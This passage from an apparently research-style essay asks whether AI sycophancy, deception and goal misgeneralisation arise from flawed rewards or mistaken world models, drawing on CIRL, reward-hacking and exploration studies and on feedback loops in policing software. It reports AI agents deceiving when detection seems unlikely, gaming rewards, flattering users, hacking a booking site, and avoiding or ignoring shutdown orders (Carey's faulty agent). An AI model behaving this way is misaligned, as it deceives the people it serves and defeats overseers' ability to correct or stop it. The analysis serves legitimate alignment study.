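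A small change in the weights given to two reward signals can change which answer scores highest, even if the system's knowledge stays the same. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.4, while users' ratings give them 0.6 and 0.9. If the two signals count equally, the honest answer scores 0.70 and the flattering one 0.65. If the weight on the main signal falls to 40 per cent, the honest answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.70.

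OpenAI's tests before the launch mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead. It finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday night to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

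Because users liked the new version, a system with a perfect model of their approval might well have behaved the same way. A wrong model could still have contributed, because separate thumbs ratings are the kind of feedback that can trap the sycophantic agent of Xu and colleagues. Outsiders cannot check this, because OpenAI did not publish approval rates for flattering and honest answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so it did not isolate the effect of the reward. Still, the reward explains what happened even if the system's world model was correct.

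### A goal that fitted the training

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the two established faults by how well the agent scores on the reward it was trained to earn. An agent with a misspecified reward scores well while doing something its designers did not intend, whereas an agent whose goal has misgeneralised scores badly because it is competently pursuing something else.

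"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" is best known for an agent that learned to reach a coin at the end of a level and kept running to the end after the coin was moved. The paper also describes an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When offered a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. Another agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so it learned to collect them, and when keys became plentiful it went on collecting more than it could use.

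When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. Its network could represent both "go to the coin" and "go to the end", so it needed only enough examples to tell them apart. By contrast, honesty in one answer out of ten did not end the other agent's sycophancy.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order alongside a partner that knew the order. When they replaced the partner with one that always took a wrong order, the agent followed the new partner despite repeated penalties, even though it could observe its past rewards. They conclude that its goal had become to follow the partner. An unshakeable belief that the partner knew the right order would have produced the same behaviour.

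Continued learning can also correct a misgeneralised goal. In another of their experiments, an agent that never stopped learning earned rewards by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were left standing. At first it was so clumsy that getting better at chopping always increased its reward, but once it was skilled, it cleared nearly every tree. It then earned almost no reward for a long period before it learned to leave enough trees standing. When the researchers changed the game so that trees could not grow back once all of them were gone, the agent cut them all down and could not recover.

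Newer work finds the same pattern in language models. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) trained a model on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. The model learned to choose by position, and its written reasoning could support the correct answer while it selected the rewarded letter. This is good evidence for the reward-or-goal view, because the model had worked out the correct answer but chose a different one.

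### Four agents that agree with mistaken users

Imagine four chatbots that all agree with users who are wrong.

- The paid agent knows that agreement wins approval 90 per cent of the time and honesty 60 per cent.
- The either-or agent is the sycophantic agent of Xu and colleagues, which assumes that the two rates add up to one. Agreement wins approval 60 per cent of the time and honesty 90 per cent, but it expects 40 per cent from honesty.
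- The agreeable agent trained on a reward for accuracy, with users who were always right, and came to value agreement for itself.
- The inexperienced agent could believe any pair of rates. It faces the same rates as the either-or agent and also expects honesty to win approval 40 per cent of the time, but only because it has never tried it.

| Agent | If told the true approval rates | If developers change the reward to favour honesty | If made to be honest for a while |
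|---|---|---|---|
| Paid | Still agrees | Becomes honest | Goes back to agreeing |
| Either-or | Becomes honest only if this outweighs its own records | Becomes honest only if agreement now fails more often than it succeeds | Stays honest if more than a fifth of all its answers have been honest |
| Agreeable | Still agrees | Still agrees, unless further training changes its goal | Goes back to agreeing, unless further training changes its goal |
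| Inexperienced | Becomes honest | Becomes honest only if agreement now wins less than 40 per cent | Becomes honest |

For the either-or and inexperienced agents, honesty already earns more reward than agreement. Raising the reward for honesty further has no effect because these agents never receive it. Developers would have to lower the reward for agreement instead.

These two agents behave the same until somebody makes them give honest answers. Suppose each has given 1,000 agreeing answers. If the inexperienced agent's low opinion of honesty carries as much weight as ten past honest answers, four of them approved, it will need about seven honest answers on average to change its mind, while the either-or agent will need more than 250.

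The faults are less separate than the table makes them look. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that developers can specify a goal imperfectly and the system can then misgeneralise it. A system with both faults can also have a wrong world model.

The either-or agent also makes it hard to separate beliefs from rewards. In the framework of Xu and colleagues, the "world" that this agent models is the reward signal, meaning the ratings of users or of a reward model. The agent may correctly believe that the earth is round but be wrong about what gets rewarded, which could fairly be called a reward problem. Xu and colleagues blame the combination of an imperfect reward model and a misspecified agent, and say that developers have to address both.

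Calling sycophancy a reward problem would suggest the wrong remedy, because honesty already earns more reward than agreement and the agent still agrees. The overconfident deceiver is even harder to describe as a reward problem, because its only error is underestimating how often its overseers will catch it. A wrong world model is therefore a different fault from a bad reward, although the two are easily confused in sycophancy.

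### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the question

An observer who sees only the answers on which the four agents agree cannot tell which agent gave them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general result of this kind in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They studied how to infer what people want from what people do, but the mathematics applies to any agent.

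They divide an agent into a reward function R, which says how good each action is in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's rationality, biases and false beliefs. A pair (p, R) explains the behaviour π if p(R) = π. Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. To prove it, let p be the planner that produces π whatever the reward.

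More observation doesn't help, because the theorem holds even if the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation. It might seem that the simplest explanation must be the right one. However, Armstrong and Mindermann argue that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be:

- The agent wants nothing and behaves this way regardless.
- It wants to do exactly what it does, and does it.
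- It wants to avoid doing exactly what it does, and always picks the worst action by its own standard.

They also show that for every reasonable explanation, there is another of similar complexity in which the agent wants the opposite. For example, the chatbot will agree with the user if it wants approval and expects agreement to win approval 60 per cent of the time and honesty 40 per cent. It will also agree if it wants disapproval and mistakenly swaps the two figures.

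An observer therefore has to assume something about the agent that cannot be inferred from its behaviour. People routinely do this when they judge one another irrational, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that they often agree in these judgements. AI developers are better placed than observers of people because they know what data the agent received and can set up new situations for it. If they assume that it learns normally from evidence, they can rule out the chatbot that wants disapproval, because it would soon learn from its records that agreement wins approval more than 40 per cent of the time.

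The same ambiguity affects training. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) describes an agent that earns a reward when a lamp is lit. Pressing a button always lights the lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else lights it. An agent that wants light and an agent that wants to press buttons will behave identically, so training that selects agents by their behaviour cannot favour either. The reward arrives when the lamp lights, not when the button is pressed, which is a clue that the lamp is what matters, but the button-presser does not need to use it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the general point that if the training situations fit two substantially different goals, training may produce an agent that pursues the unintended one in other situations.

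### What interventions and internal measurements can add

Disconnecting the button from the lamp would distinguish the two agents only if they knew it was disconnected. An agent that wanted light and still believed the button worked would keep pressing it. A good test therefore changes the agent's beliefs but not its goal, or the reverse, and checks that the change took effect. One could ask the agent to predict whether the lamp will light. If it says no and presses anyway, its goal was probably not light.

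Researchers also need to rule out plain incompetence. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) did this by scoring agents on the proxy goal they seemed to be pursuing, such as reaching the place where the reward used to be, even though that goal was never used in training. Agents that failed at the intended goal could still achieve the proxy. This shows that the agents were capable, but not whether they were pursuing the wrong goal or were wrong about where the reward was.

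The agent that played the coin game is the standard example of a wrong goal, but it also had a wrong model of reward. It consisted of a critic, which learned to predict future reward, and an actor, which chose the moves. Langosco and colleagues showed the critic 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. Its predictions were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference.

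Correcting that model might not have changed the agent's behaviour, however. The critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall at the end of the level. When the researchers made the wall permeable, an actor following the critic's predictions would have stopped at the wall or come back to it, but the actor carried on through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. It had learned to move right, even though the critic had learned to value the wall. An internal belief is useful for diagnosis only if it drives the agent's choices, and researchers can test whether it does only by changing the belief and watching what the agent does.

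A language model's written reasoning is another possible source of evidence. The model that chose by position had often reasoned its way to the correct answer, so ignorance of the subject was not the cause. But its reasoning does not show whether it had come to prefer option A itself, or wanted the reward and expected A to earn it, as A had throughout training. Reasoning still reveals more than the final answer does. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* cites a 2026 study by Young of models that followed misleading hints. In 55.4 per cent of those cases, the reasoning acknowledged the hint and the answer did not, while the reverse happened in 0.5 per cent.

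### An agent that misreads the people it serves

An agent's beliefs are hardest to distinguish from its goals when its goal is to do whatever people want. If it is wrong about what they want, it will behave like an agent with a bad goal.

Such an agent may have no reason to accept correction, although researchers once hoped it would at least do that. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), an agent tries to maximise a person's reward without knowing what that reward is, and learns about it from the person's actions. If the person orders it to shut down, the order is evidence that carrying on would be bad, so the agent has a reason to obey. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) showed that this reason can disappear if the agent's model of human preferences contains an error.

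In Carey's game, a risky plan is worth 2 − 52θ to the person. The value of θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the person knows which, so the plan is worth either 2 or −50. A safe alternative is worth 1, and shutting down is worth 0. In one case out of ten, a programming error makes the agent believe the plan is worth 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54.

The faulty agent is uncertain about θ, as the designers intended, but nothing it could learn about θ would make shutting down worthwhile. It expects people to make occasional mistakes, so it interprets any order to shut down as one and carries on. In the 5 per cent of games in which the agent is faulty and θ is 1, the person loses 50, and these losses make the average result negative whatever orders the person gives.

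Carey then considered an agent programmed to obey shutdown orders. The person can now order the safe alternative and shut the agent down if it disobeys, which gives an average of 0.9. But the faulty agent will avoid the situation in which the person could shut it down if it finds a way to do so, because it thinks a shutdown would be a mistake.

Checking the agent's predictions may not reveal the error. Under an earlier proposal, an agent would follow orders for a trial period, and act on its own judgement only if its model had predicted those orders well. Carey imagines a person who always chooses the better of two actions, and an agent that cannot tell them apart. The agent records both as the same action, so its predictions are perfect, but after the trial period it takes the worse one every time. In this case of hidden misfit, if the better action were shutting down, the agent would always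 ignore the order to shut down.

*Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which a CIRL agent obeys. These include that people never ask for a shutdown when it isn't needed and that the agent knows what they have observed. Operators who sometimes act on a hunch, or on information the agent lacks, would not meet these conditions.

Dragan is more optimistic about agents that mistakenly think they are doing what people want. She argues that, unlike an agent that knows people would object to its actions, a mistaken one has no reason to hide them, so its overseers will have plenty of chances to step in. She adds that developers must also teach agents to ask for oversight of important decisions. This condition matters because an agent with nothing to hide can still resist oversight, as Carey's faulty agent does when it avoids the off switch to protect people from what it takes to be their own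 error.

Such errors can come from human feedback as well as from mistakes in the code. In one of Dragan's examples, a user asks for a table at a full restaurant. The system hacks the booking site and replaces someone else's reservation, and the user, who sees only that there is a table, gives it a thumbs-up. A system that learns preferences from such ratings will conclude that people approve of the hacking. Dragan thinks systems should stay uncertain about what people want instead of settling on a single estimate, which would help when the feedback fits several explanations. But if the feedback is systematically biased, a system that treats it as accurate will grow more certain of the wrong answer.

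### False beliefs that hide a bad goal

A false belief can also make an agent with a bad goal behave well. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* calls this suboptimality alignment, and gives the example of a cleaning robot whose goal is to minimise the amount of stuff in existence. The robot wrongly believes that the dirt it cleans up is destroyed, so it cleans diligently and does well in training. If it later discovers that the dirt still exists, it will stop cleaning and look for another way to reduce the amount of stuff.

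An agent can behave badly without holding a false belief. In a second example, an agent knows one simple way to reach its goal, which happens to suit its designers. It behaves well until it has run long enough to think of a more complicated way that does not suit them.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with two learned models, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that evaluates those results. The paper explains that improving the first model would normally make the agent more reliable in new situations. But if the second model is biased, improving the first will only make the agent plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

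The pessimistic agent of Xu and colleagues is in the same position as the robot. It stays honest only because its model class excludes any risk of detection below 90 per cent. If the true risk were 20 per cent, deception would be worth 60 on average, against 10 for honesty. Developers who widened the model class to include the true risk, and then gave the agent evidence of it, would correct its world model and cause it to deceive.

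## Whether language models learn in the way the theory assumes

The agents described so far are mathematical models. Xu and colleagues also ran two experiments on language models: Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. They put the results of a model's recent choices into its next prompt, without retraining it, and treated its response as an update of its beliefs. They justify this by citing theoretical work suggesting that language models process examples in a prompt roughly according to Bayes' rule.

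### Approval rates and agreement

In the first experiment, the model responds to a user's false claim with one of two actions, AGREE or CORRECT. The prompt tells it to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score" of 0 or 1 and to check its history for what actually gets rewarded. The researchers tried ten approval rates (chances of a score of 1) for each action, giving 100 combinations. For each combination, the model made 50 consecutive choices, seeing only its latest 10 results, and the researchers repeated this with 10 random seeds. They measured how often the model agreed and how often it switched actions in the last fifth of each run.

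The results match the theory's four regions. The last column of the table shows what a much simpler learner would do, which repeats an action that has just won approval and switches after a failure.

| Approval rates | Theory | The six models | Simple rule, with "high" as 90 per cent and "low" as 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement low, honesty high | Honest | Agreed almost never | Agrees 10 per cent of the time |
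| Agreement high, honesty low | Agrees | Agreed almost always | Agrees 90 per cent of the time |
| Both high | Settles on either | Varied widely between runs | Keeps to one action for about ten choices, then changes |
| Both low | Alternates | Switched most often | Switches nine times in ten |

The simple rule has no model of users and uses only one result, yet it produces much the same pattern. So does a learner that estimates the two approval rates separately but never experiments. When both rates are high, it stays with whatever it tried first, and when both are low, it switches actions after each failure. The grid therefore has no condition that distinguishes a wrong model class from a lack of exploration.

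Some of the cells could have distinguished the theory from the simple rule. If agreement wins approval 20 per cent of the time and honesty 40 per cent, an agent that assumes the two rates add up to one should agree 25 per cent of the time, and an agent that follows the simple rule 43 per cent. Xu and colleagues count switches but do not test the models against these predictions.

The short memory is also a problem, because the theory is about what happens as evidence accumulates. Suppose the either-or agent always agrees and wins approval 60 per cent of the time. With a full memory, it becomes increasingly certain that agreeing is the better choice. If it remembers only ten results, there is a 17 per cent chance that fewer than five of any ten answers win approval, which would make it switch to honesty. An agent that forgets this quickly is unlikely to get stuck permanently, so one that was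 steadily agreeing when its run ended after 50 steps might have switched later.

The experiment also did not establish that the models held the either-or belief. Xu and colleagues assumed that training had already taught the models to confuse satisfaction with agreement, but did not measure how much approval a model expected from the action it was not taking.

The names of the actions, AGREE and CORRECT, may have mattered too, since both words carry meaning and "correct" is also the ordinary word for a right answer. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave language models three options with fixed rewards and changed only the labels. They scored each run from 0 (always choosing the best option) to 1 (always choosing the worst). In a task about recommending clothes, OLMo-3.1-32B scored 0.00 when the best option was called "Highest" and 1.00 when the worst one was. Qwen3-32B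 went from 0.01 to 0.90 with the same change. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was much less affected by these labels, scoring 0.15 and 0.22, but it went from 0.07 to 0.56 when the labels drew on knowledge of clothes. With meaningless strings as labels, Qwen3 and Gemini did about as well as a standard algorithm.

### The deception game

The second experiment used the payoffs of the deception model, so deception had a higher average payoff than honesty only if the risk of detection was below 0.45. The researchers called the actions EXPLOIT and REPORT. They set the true risk at eleven levels from 0 to 1, again with 50 choices, a memory of 10 and 10 seeds, and measured behaviour over the last 20 choices. They gave each model three personas.

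| Persona | What the prompt told the model | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident hacker | The risk is below 10 per cent, and "you rarely update this belief, even after failures" | Deceived almost always, even when every attempt failed |
| Conflicted decision-maker | Estimate the risk from the record, but keep the estimate between 10 and 60 per cent | Deceived less as the risk rose, but often continued above 0.45 |
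| Pessimistic security researcher | The risk is above 90 per cent, and safety is the highest priority | Deceived almost never, even when detection was impossible |

Xu and colleagues told the overconfident model to ignore its failures, and it followed that instruction, which is useful to know because an operator could write such a prompt by accident. They conclude that behaviour depends on the agent's beliefs and not on the true risk, but their experiment does not show that a model with a low estimate of the risk would keep that estimate after 50 failures. A prompt that gave the estimate without the instruction about updating would have tested that.

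The pessimistic prompt changes the model's goal as well as its belief. A model that puts safety first would report even if it knew nobody could catch it. Its honesty at zero risk is therefore not evidence that pessimistic beliefs keep a model honest.

The conflicted persona is the most interesting of the three because its prompt told it to learn. According to the theory, it should eventually stop deceiving when the risk is above 45 per cent. Xu and colleagues interpret its continuing deception as a sign that deception remains rationalizable. A simpler explanation is that its earlier failures dropped out of its history. Suppose a model follows the prompt exactly and tries deception whenever its history contains no attempt. If every attempt fails, the first failure raises its estimate of the risk to 60 per cent, and it reports for the next ten steps. The failure then drops out of its history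 and it tries again, so it deceives once every 11 steps. The limited history can also explain why models sometimes reported when deception would have been the better choice. Even at a risk of 20 per cent, a failed first attempt would lead the model to report for ten steps.

### Gathering evidence and using it

More direct tests show that language models in 2024 mostly did not explore. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 choose repeatedly among five options. One option gave a reward 60 per cent of the time and the others 40 per cent. In more than 60 per cent of runs with a plain prompt, GPT-4 abandoned the best option early and never returned to it. Only GPT-4 explored reliably, and only with a prompt that hinted it should explore, asked for step-by-step reasoning and summarised each option's average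 reward.

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) looked for the reason, using Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Given ten options and 50 steps, the two larger models tried only about 65 per cent of the options. When the researchers made the models try every option first, the largest one came close to the best standard algorithm. It could evidently choose well once it had the information, so in this task it had lacked experience, not a richer model class. This is good support for the missing-experience view, although the options were separate buttons with separate rewards, which give a model little reason to assume that one gives a reward only if another does not.

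The same study found two faults that belong to neither view. The researchers asked the largest model to work out which option the standard algorithm would choose, and then to choose it. Its working was right 87 per cent of the time, but in those cases it took the recommended option only 21 per cent of the time. In 58 per cent of them it took the best of the options it had already tried. The smallest model tended to repeat whatever action filled its prompt. After long runs of a single action, it chose that action again 96 per cent of the time, regardless of the reward. The largest model mostly avoided this. In an experiment that feeds a model its own history, such copying could look like a self-confirming belief.

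Later models have also explored too little in some tasks. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) built search tasks with deliberate traps, such as a tree in which some branches score well at first and then stop improving. On the tree, GPT-5 scored between 62 and 79 per cent as much as a baseline only a few lines long, depending on how many steps it had. Splitting the same number of steps between several independent attempts improved the models' results, although the researchers proved that this could not help an ideal searcher. It may help the models because each new attempt is not tied to choices made in an earlier one.

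*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) measured separately how well models gather evidence and how well they use it. In the task, one of four buttons shows red 90 per cent of the time and the others 50 per cent. The player presses buttons between 2 and 15 times and then names the odd one out. Presses earn no reward, so the player gives up nothing by exploring. Ideal play succeeds 67.8 per cent of the time. The best models succeeded about 61 per cent of the time, as did the 46 people who completed the task.

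To find where the losses came from, the researchers calculated how often each player would have succeeded if it had drawn the best possible conclusion from the evidence it gathered. Several models with extended reasoning drew conclusions as well as people did or better, but every model chose its button presses less well than people did. On average, extended reasoning cut the losses from poor conclusions by 10.9 percentage points and the losses from poorly chosen presses by only 3.0. So a model may interpret evidence adequately and still form a false belief because it collected the wrong evidence.

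### How beliefs move

The theory also assumes that beliefs settle on the best-fit model, as they do under Bayes' rule. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that language models generally violate the rule when they update beliefs within a prompt, though they could already make complex updates with suitable tools. Small violations would not matter much, but the effect of large ones depends on their direction. An agent that overreacts to new results will keep abandoning its beliefs, including wrong ones, while an agent that underreacts may look trapped even if its model class contains the truth.

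A Bayesian learner cannot predict which way its own beliefs will move next, because it would already have made any change it could predict. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) uses this fact to test language models. The models' beliefs moved too much and tended to swing back, which is a sign of overreaction, and the study rules out entrenchment in earlier beliefs. *BayesBench* (2026) tested seven open-weight models and found that larger ones were better at inferring hidden quantities from accumulating evidence, but could overshoot when estimating the bias of a coin.

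*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found the opposite in long interactions. In repeated games, the internal beliefs of Llama 3.1 70B changed by about the right amount at first but by too little later, even after allowing for the fact that a Bayesian learner changes its mind less as it becomes more certain. The theory's traps should also appear in long interactions, so an experimenter who saw a language model stop responding to evidence might conclude that it had settled on a best-fit model when it had only stopped learning properly.

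The order of evidence also affects models' verdicts, whereas a Bayesian judge would reach the same verdict from the same independent items of evidence in any order. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports that models' conviction rates fell sharply when weak evidence came after strong evidence, and that such departures from Bayesian judgement persisted even when the researchers told the models to follow Bayes' rule. The conflicted persona of Xu and colleagues depends on this sort of instruction.

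Language models may still have world models. Xu and colleagues cite studies that found representations of space and time inside language models, and of the board in a model trained on the game Othello, where the representation affected the model's predictions. The theorem of Richens and colleagues also suggests that any sufficiently capable agent has a world model. But a model that can represent an Othello board may still be unable to represent a user who would approve of both flattery and correction. The theory depends on limits like this one, which the cited studies did not test for.

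### Learning in training

The experiments with prompts also leave out training itself, which is where developers use human feedback. In the usual method, as Schmied and colleagues describe it, training makes an answer more likely if its reward is above a baseline and less likely if it is below, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Suppose a model agrees in a fraction α of its answers, and a single adjustable number, the log odds of honesty, controls this choice. Leaving the penalty aside, training changes that number on average in proportion to

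α · (1 − α) · (p_H − p_S)

where p_H and p_S are the approval rates for honesty and agreement. The direction of the change depends only on which rate is higher, and the threshold of 0.5 does not come into it. If agreement wins approval 60 per cent of the time and honesty 90 per cent, training pushes the model towards honesty from any starting point. The push is about 25 times weaker when the model agrees 99 per cent of the time than when it agrees half the time, because it so rarely gives an honest answer that training could reward.

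A model trained in this way can therefore stay sycophantic for a long time, but the reason is that it lacks experience. It may also get unlucky with its early samples, or the penalty may keep it near where it started. A real network shares its parameters between many kinds of answer, so it could behave as if approval for one answer counted against the other, but this would need evidence.

Training can also change how much a model explores afterwards. Schmied and colleagues found that reinforcement learning led their smallest model to try more of the options, and that a bonus for trying new ones raised the share it tried from 50 to 70 per cent. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that models trained on bandit problems earned more on average than untrained ones and did about as well as standard algorithms, but were more likely to make the shopkeeper's mistake of giving up exploring too early,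 and so to fail badly.

### One bit of warning

An experiment from April 2026 shows how quickly language models can correct harmful behaviour and what they need to do so. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash in five small grid games with hidden dangers. After each dangerous action, the agent received a warning with no explanation. Every few attempts, it reviewed the results and rewrote a short list of rules for itself, the only thing it carried forward. Claude typically finished with no warnings in any of the five games, usually after one or two rounds of review (5 to 15 attempts in total).

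In one game, a box blocks the agent's path to its goal. Pushing the box into a corner, where it can't be moved again, earns 45 points, and taking a detour earns 43. A hidden score deducts 10 points for the irreversible push. Agents given warnings learned to take the detour. Agents that reviewed only their points dismissed it as inefficient, which was correct by the points they could see. The fault was in their reward, so no amount of experience with that reward would have corrected it.

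Another game offers an item worth 5 points that also makes most of the agent's later moves random. Agents that took it typically finished with 1 point instead of 44. In this game, agents that reviewed only their points learned to avoid the item in one round, without any warnings. Yudkowsky expected experience to correct this kind of error, because it lowered the agent's reward and the agent could see that it did.

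Claude's score fell in a third game, where agents were supposed to go clockwise round a track. It did so from the start, earning 10 points, but typically earned −5 after reviewing its points for two rounds. A mistaken belief about what earns points fits this result better than Gallego's explanation, reward hacking, because an agent that hacks a reward should end up with more of it. That would make this a small example of learning that leaves an agent worse off by its own standard, though three rounds are too few to show whether the agent would have recovered. The comparison between agents with and without the danger signal is also flawed. Those without it were told "No safety warnings" after every attempt, including the dangerous ones, so they had false reassurance as well as less information.

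The warnings worked only because the agents had enough information about the games to find alternatives. When Gallego gave them minimal descriptions of the games, they could not come up with any, and the warnings did not help. Adding a few sentences to the prompt about how the game worked, without mentioning what was dangerous, solved this. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to widening a model class.

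When false warnings appeared on half of all safe steps, the average score fell by only 15 per cent, although in one game it fell by 59 per cent. Gallego did not test missing warnings, but expects them to be worse. They would leave the misfit hidden. An agent that depends on such warnings is not correcting itself in the strict sense, because someone else has to supply them.

### An experiment that could decide the matter

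A better test would control the record the model sees, instead of letting the model's own choices produce it, and would measure what the model predicts for both actions. Suppose researchers give a model one of three records of 100 past answers. The either-or learner assumes that the two approval rates add up to one. The separate learner estimates each rate separately and starts with a low estimate for honesty, equivalent to four approvals in ten answers. The copier repeats the most common action.

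| Record | Either-or learner | Separate learner | Copier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 agreeing answers, 60 approved | Expects 40 per cent from honesty and agrees | Expects 40 per cent from honesty and agrees | Agrees |
| 90 agreeing answers, 54 approved; 10 honest ones, 9 approved | Expects 45 per cent from honesty and agrees | Expects 65 per cent from honesty and is honest | Agrees |
| 90 agreeing answers, 36 approved; 10 honest ones, 1 approved | Expects 55 per cent from honesty and is honest | Expects 25 per cent from honesty and agrees | Agrees |

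The first record is the situation in which a model gets stuck. Researchers cannot use it to tell the three apart, but they can use the other two records. In the third record, the either-or learner switches to honesty even though honesty has failed nine times out of ten, because it counts the 54 failures of agreement as evidence that honesty works. It is hard to think of another reason why a model would do this. Researchers could also identify a model that repeats whatever has just worked by varying which action came last in each record and whether it won approval.

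The two actions should have meaningless names, and the prompt should not tell the model what to believe or how to update. Researchers could ask the model what it expects, but Gemma did not act on its own calculations, so they should also infer the model's expectations from its choices. For example, they could let it choose between an honest answer and a lottery with a known chance of approval, and vary that chance until its choice changes. To check that the test works, they could train one copy of a model on many simulated users whose two approval rates always add up to one, and another copy on users whose rates are unrelated. The first copy should then behave like the either-or learner and the second like the separate learner. If ordinary models behave like the second copy, the sycophancy in the grid experiment needs another explanation.

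That would settle the question for learning within a prompt. To test training, researchers could train several copies of a model that nearly always agrees, rewarding agreement 60 per cent of the time and honesty 90 per cent. They would make 5 per cent of the training answers honest for some copies and 30 per cent for others, and continue until the copies' own preferences stopped changing. An either-or learner should come to prefer honesty only in the 30 per cent group, since it needs more than a fifth of its answers to be honest. If the usual training method works as the formula above suggests, both groups should come to prefer honesty, though the 5 per cent group should take longer.

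## Whether deployed systems have corrected their own errors

The prompt experiments lasted a few dozen steps and put nobody at risk. Deployed systems run for much longer, but outsiders rarely know what world model such a system has or what would have happened had it acted differently. Most of the evidence on policing and pricing systems therefore comes from simulations of their algorithms, while most of the evidence on language models comes from a handful of incidents in 2026.

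### Patrols that produce their own evidence

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to decide where to send officers, then adds what they find to the records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn that holds red balls for district A and black balls for district B. Each day the software draws a ball, sends its only officer to that district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the software adds another ball of the same colour. The share of each colour represents the system's estimate of where crime happens.

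If crime is equally common in both districts and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, A's long-run share of the patrols is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. So there is a one in five chance that one district will end up with more than 90 per cent of the patrols. More data won't correct this, because each district gains new balls in proportion to those it already has.

Suppose a visit finds crime 10 per cent of the time in A and 11 per cent of the time in B. Ensign and colleagues proved that B's share will approach 100 per cent, but the proof puts no limit on how long that takes. At these rates, if luck favours neither district, B needs about 30 billion balls before it holds nine-tenths of the total, which would take one officer hundreds of millions of years. Over any realistic period, early luck matters far more than the difference in crime.

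Forgetting old records makes the urn lose one colour sooner. PredPol, a commercial system that the Los Angeles police and others used, learns only from recent records, so the researchers imitated it by giving each ball a 1 per cent chance of disappearing each day. At the rates above, the urn would then hold only about ten balls, and one colour would usually disappear within a few years. After that, the officer would never again visit the district that colour represents. By a rough calculation, if the urn starts with five balls of each colour, the abandoned district will be the one with more crime about four times in ten.

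The researchers' own simulations used estimates of drug use in Oakland, California, where districts differed more. If patrols had been proportional to estimated drug use, the first of two districts would have received 57 per cent of them, but in the simulations it ended up with all of them.

Dividing the crimes found in each district by the number of visits would expose the error. Suppose B holds 90 per cent of the balls. In 1,000 days the officer will visit B about 900 times and find 99 crimes, and visit A about 100 times and find 10. The rates per visit are almost the same, at about 11 and 10 per cent. But the urn records only crimes, not visits, so B gets 99 of the 109 new balls.

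Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the records, keeping each crime with a probability equal to the other district's share of the balls. In the example, this would keep a tenth of B's 99 crimes and nine-tenths of A's 10, adding 9.9 and 9 balls on average. These are in the same ratio as the true crime rates, so B's share moves towards the correct 52 per cent. A police force could filter its records this way without access to the software's code. When the researchers tried the filter on a simulation of PredPol, patrols fluctuated around the right proportions, whereas without it they varied wildly from run to run.

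Residents' crime reports also weaken the loop, because they don't depend on where the officer goes. If reports and discoveries count equally, and both reflect the true crime rates, the researchers' formula gives the first Oakland district about 60 per cent of the patrols instead of 57.

These results describe how such systems learn and do not establish what any police force did. The model assumes that officers who visit a district find crime in proportion to how much there is. Ensign and colleagues call this assumption generous and warn that their filter might fail without it. If officers record a larger share of the offences they see in one district than in the other, the filter will preserve that bias. The urn never corrects itself, because it cannot detect that its records depend on its own decisions.

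### Sellers that ignore each other

Online sellers also use software that learns from the results of its own decisions. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, studied two competing sellers whose algorithms experiment with prices as if each seller were alone in the market. Each algorithm believes that its profit depends only on its own price and on chance. In fact, each seller's sales are

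0.48 − 0.9 × own price + 0.6 × rival's price

and there are no costs. Two sellers who understood this would compete the price down to 0.40, while a single owner of both businesses would charge 0.80. The profits at these two prices are as follows.

| | Rival charges 0.40 | Rival charges 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges 0.40 | 0.144 | 0.240 |
| Seller charges 0.80 | 0 | 0.192 |

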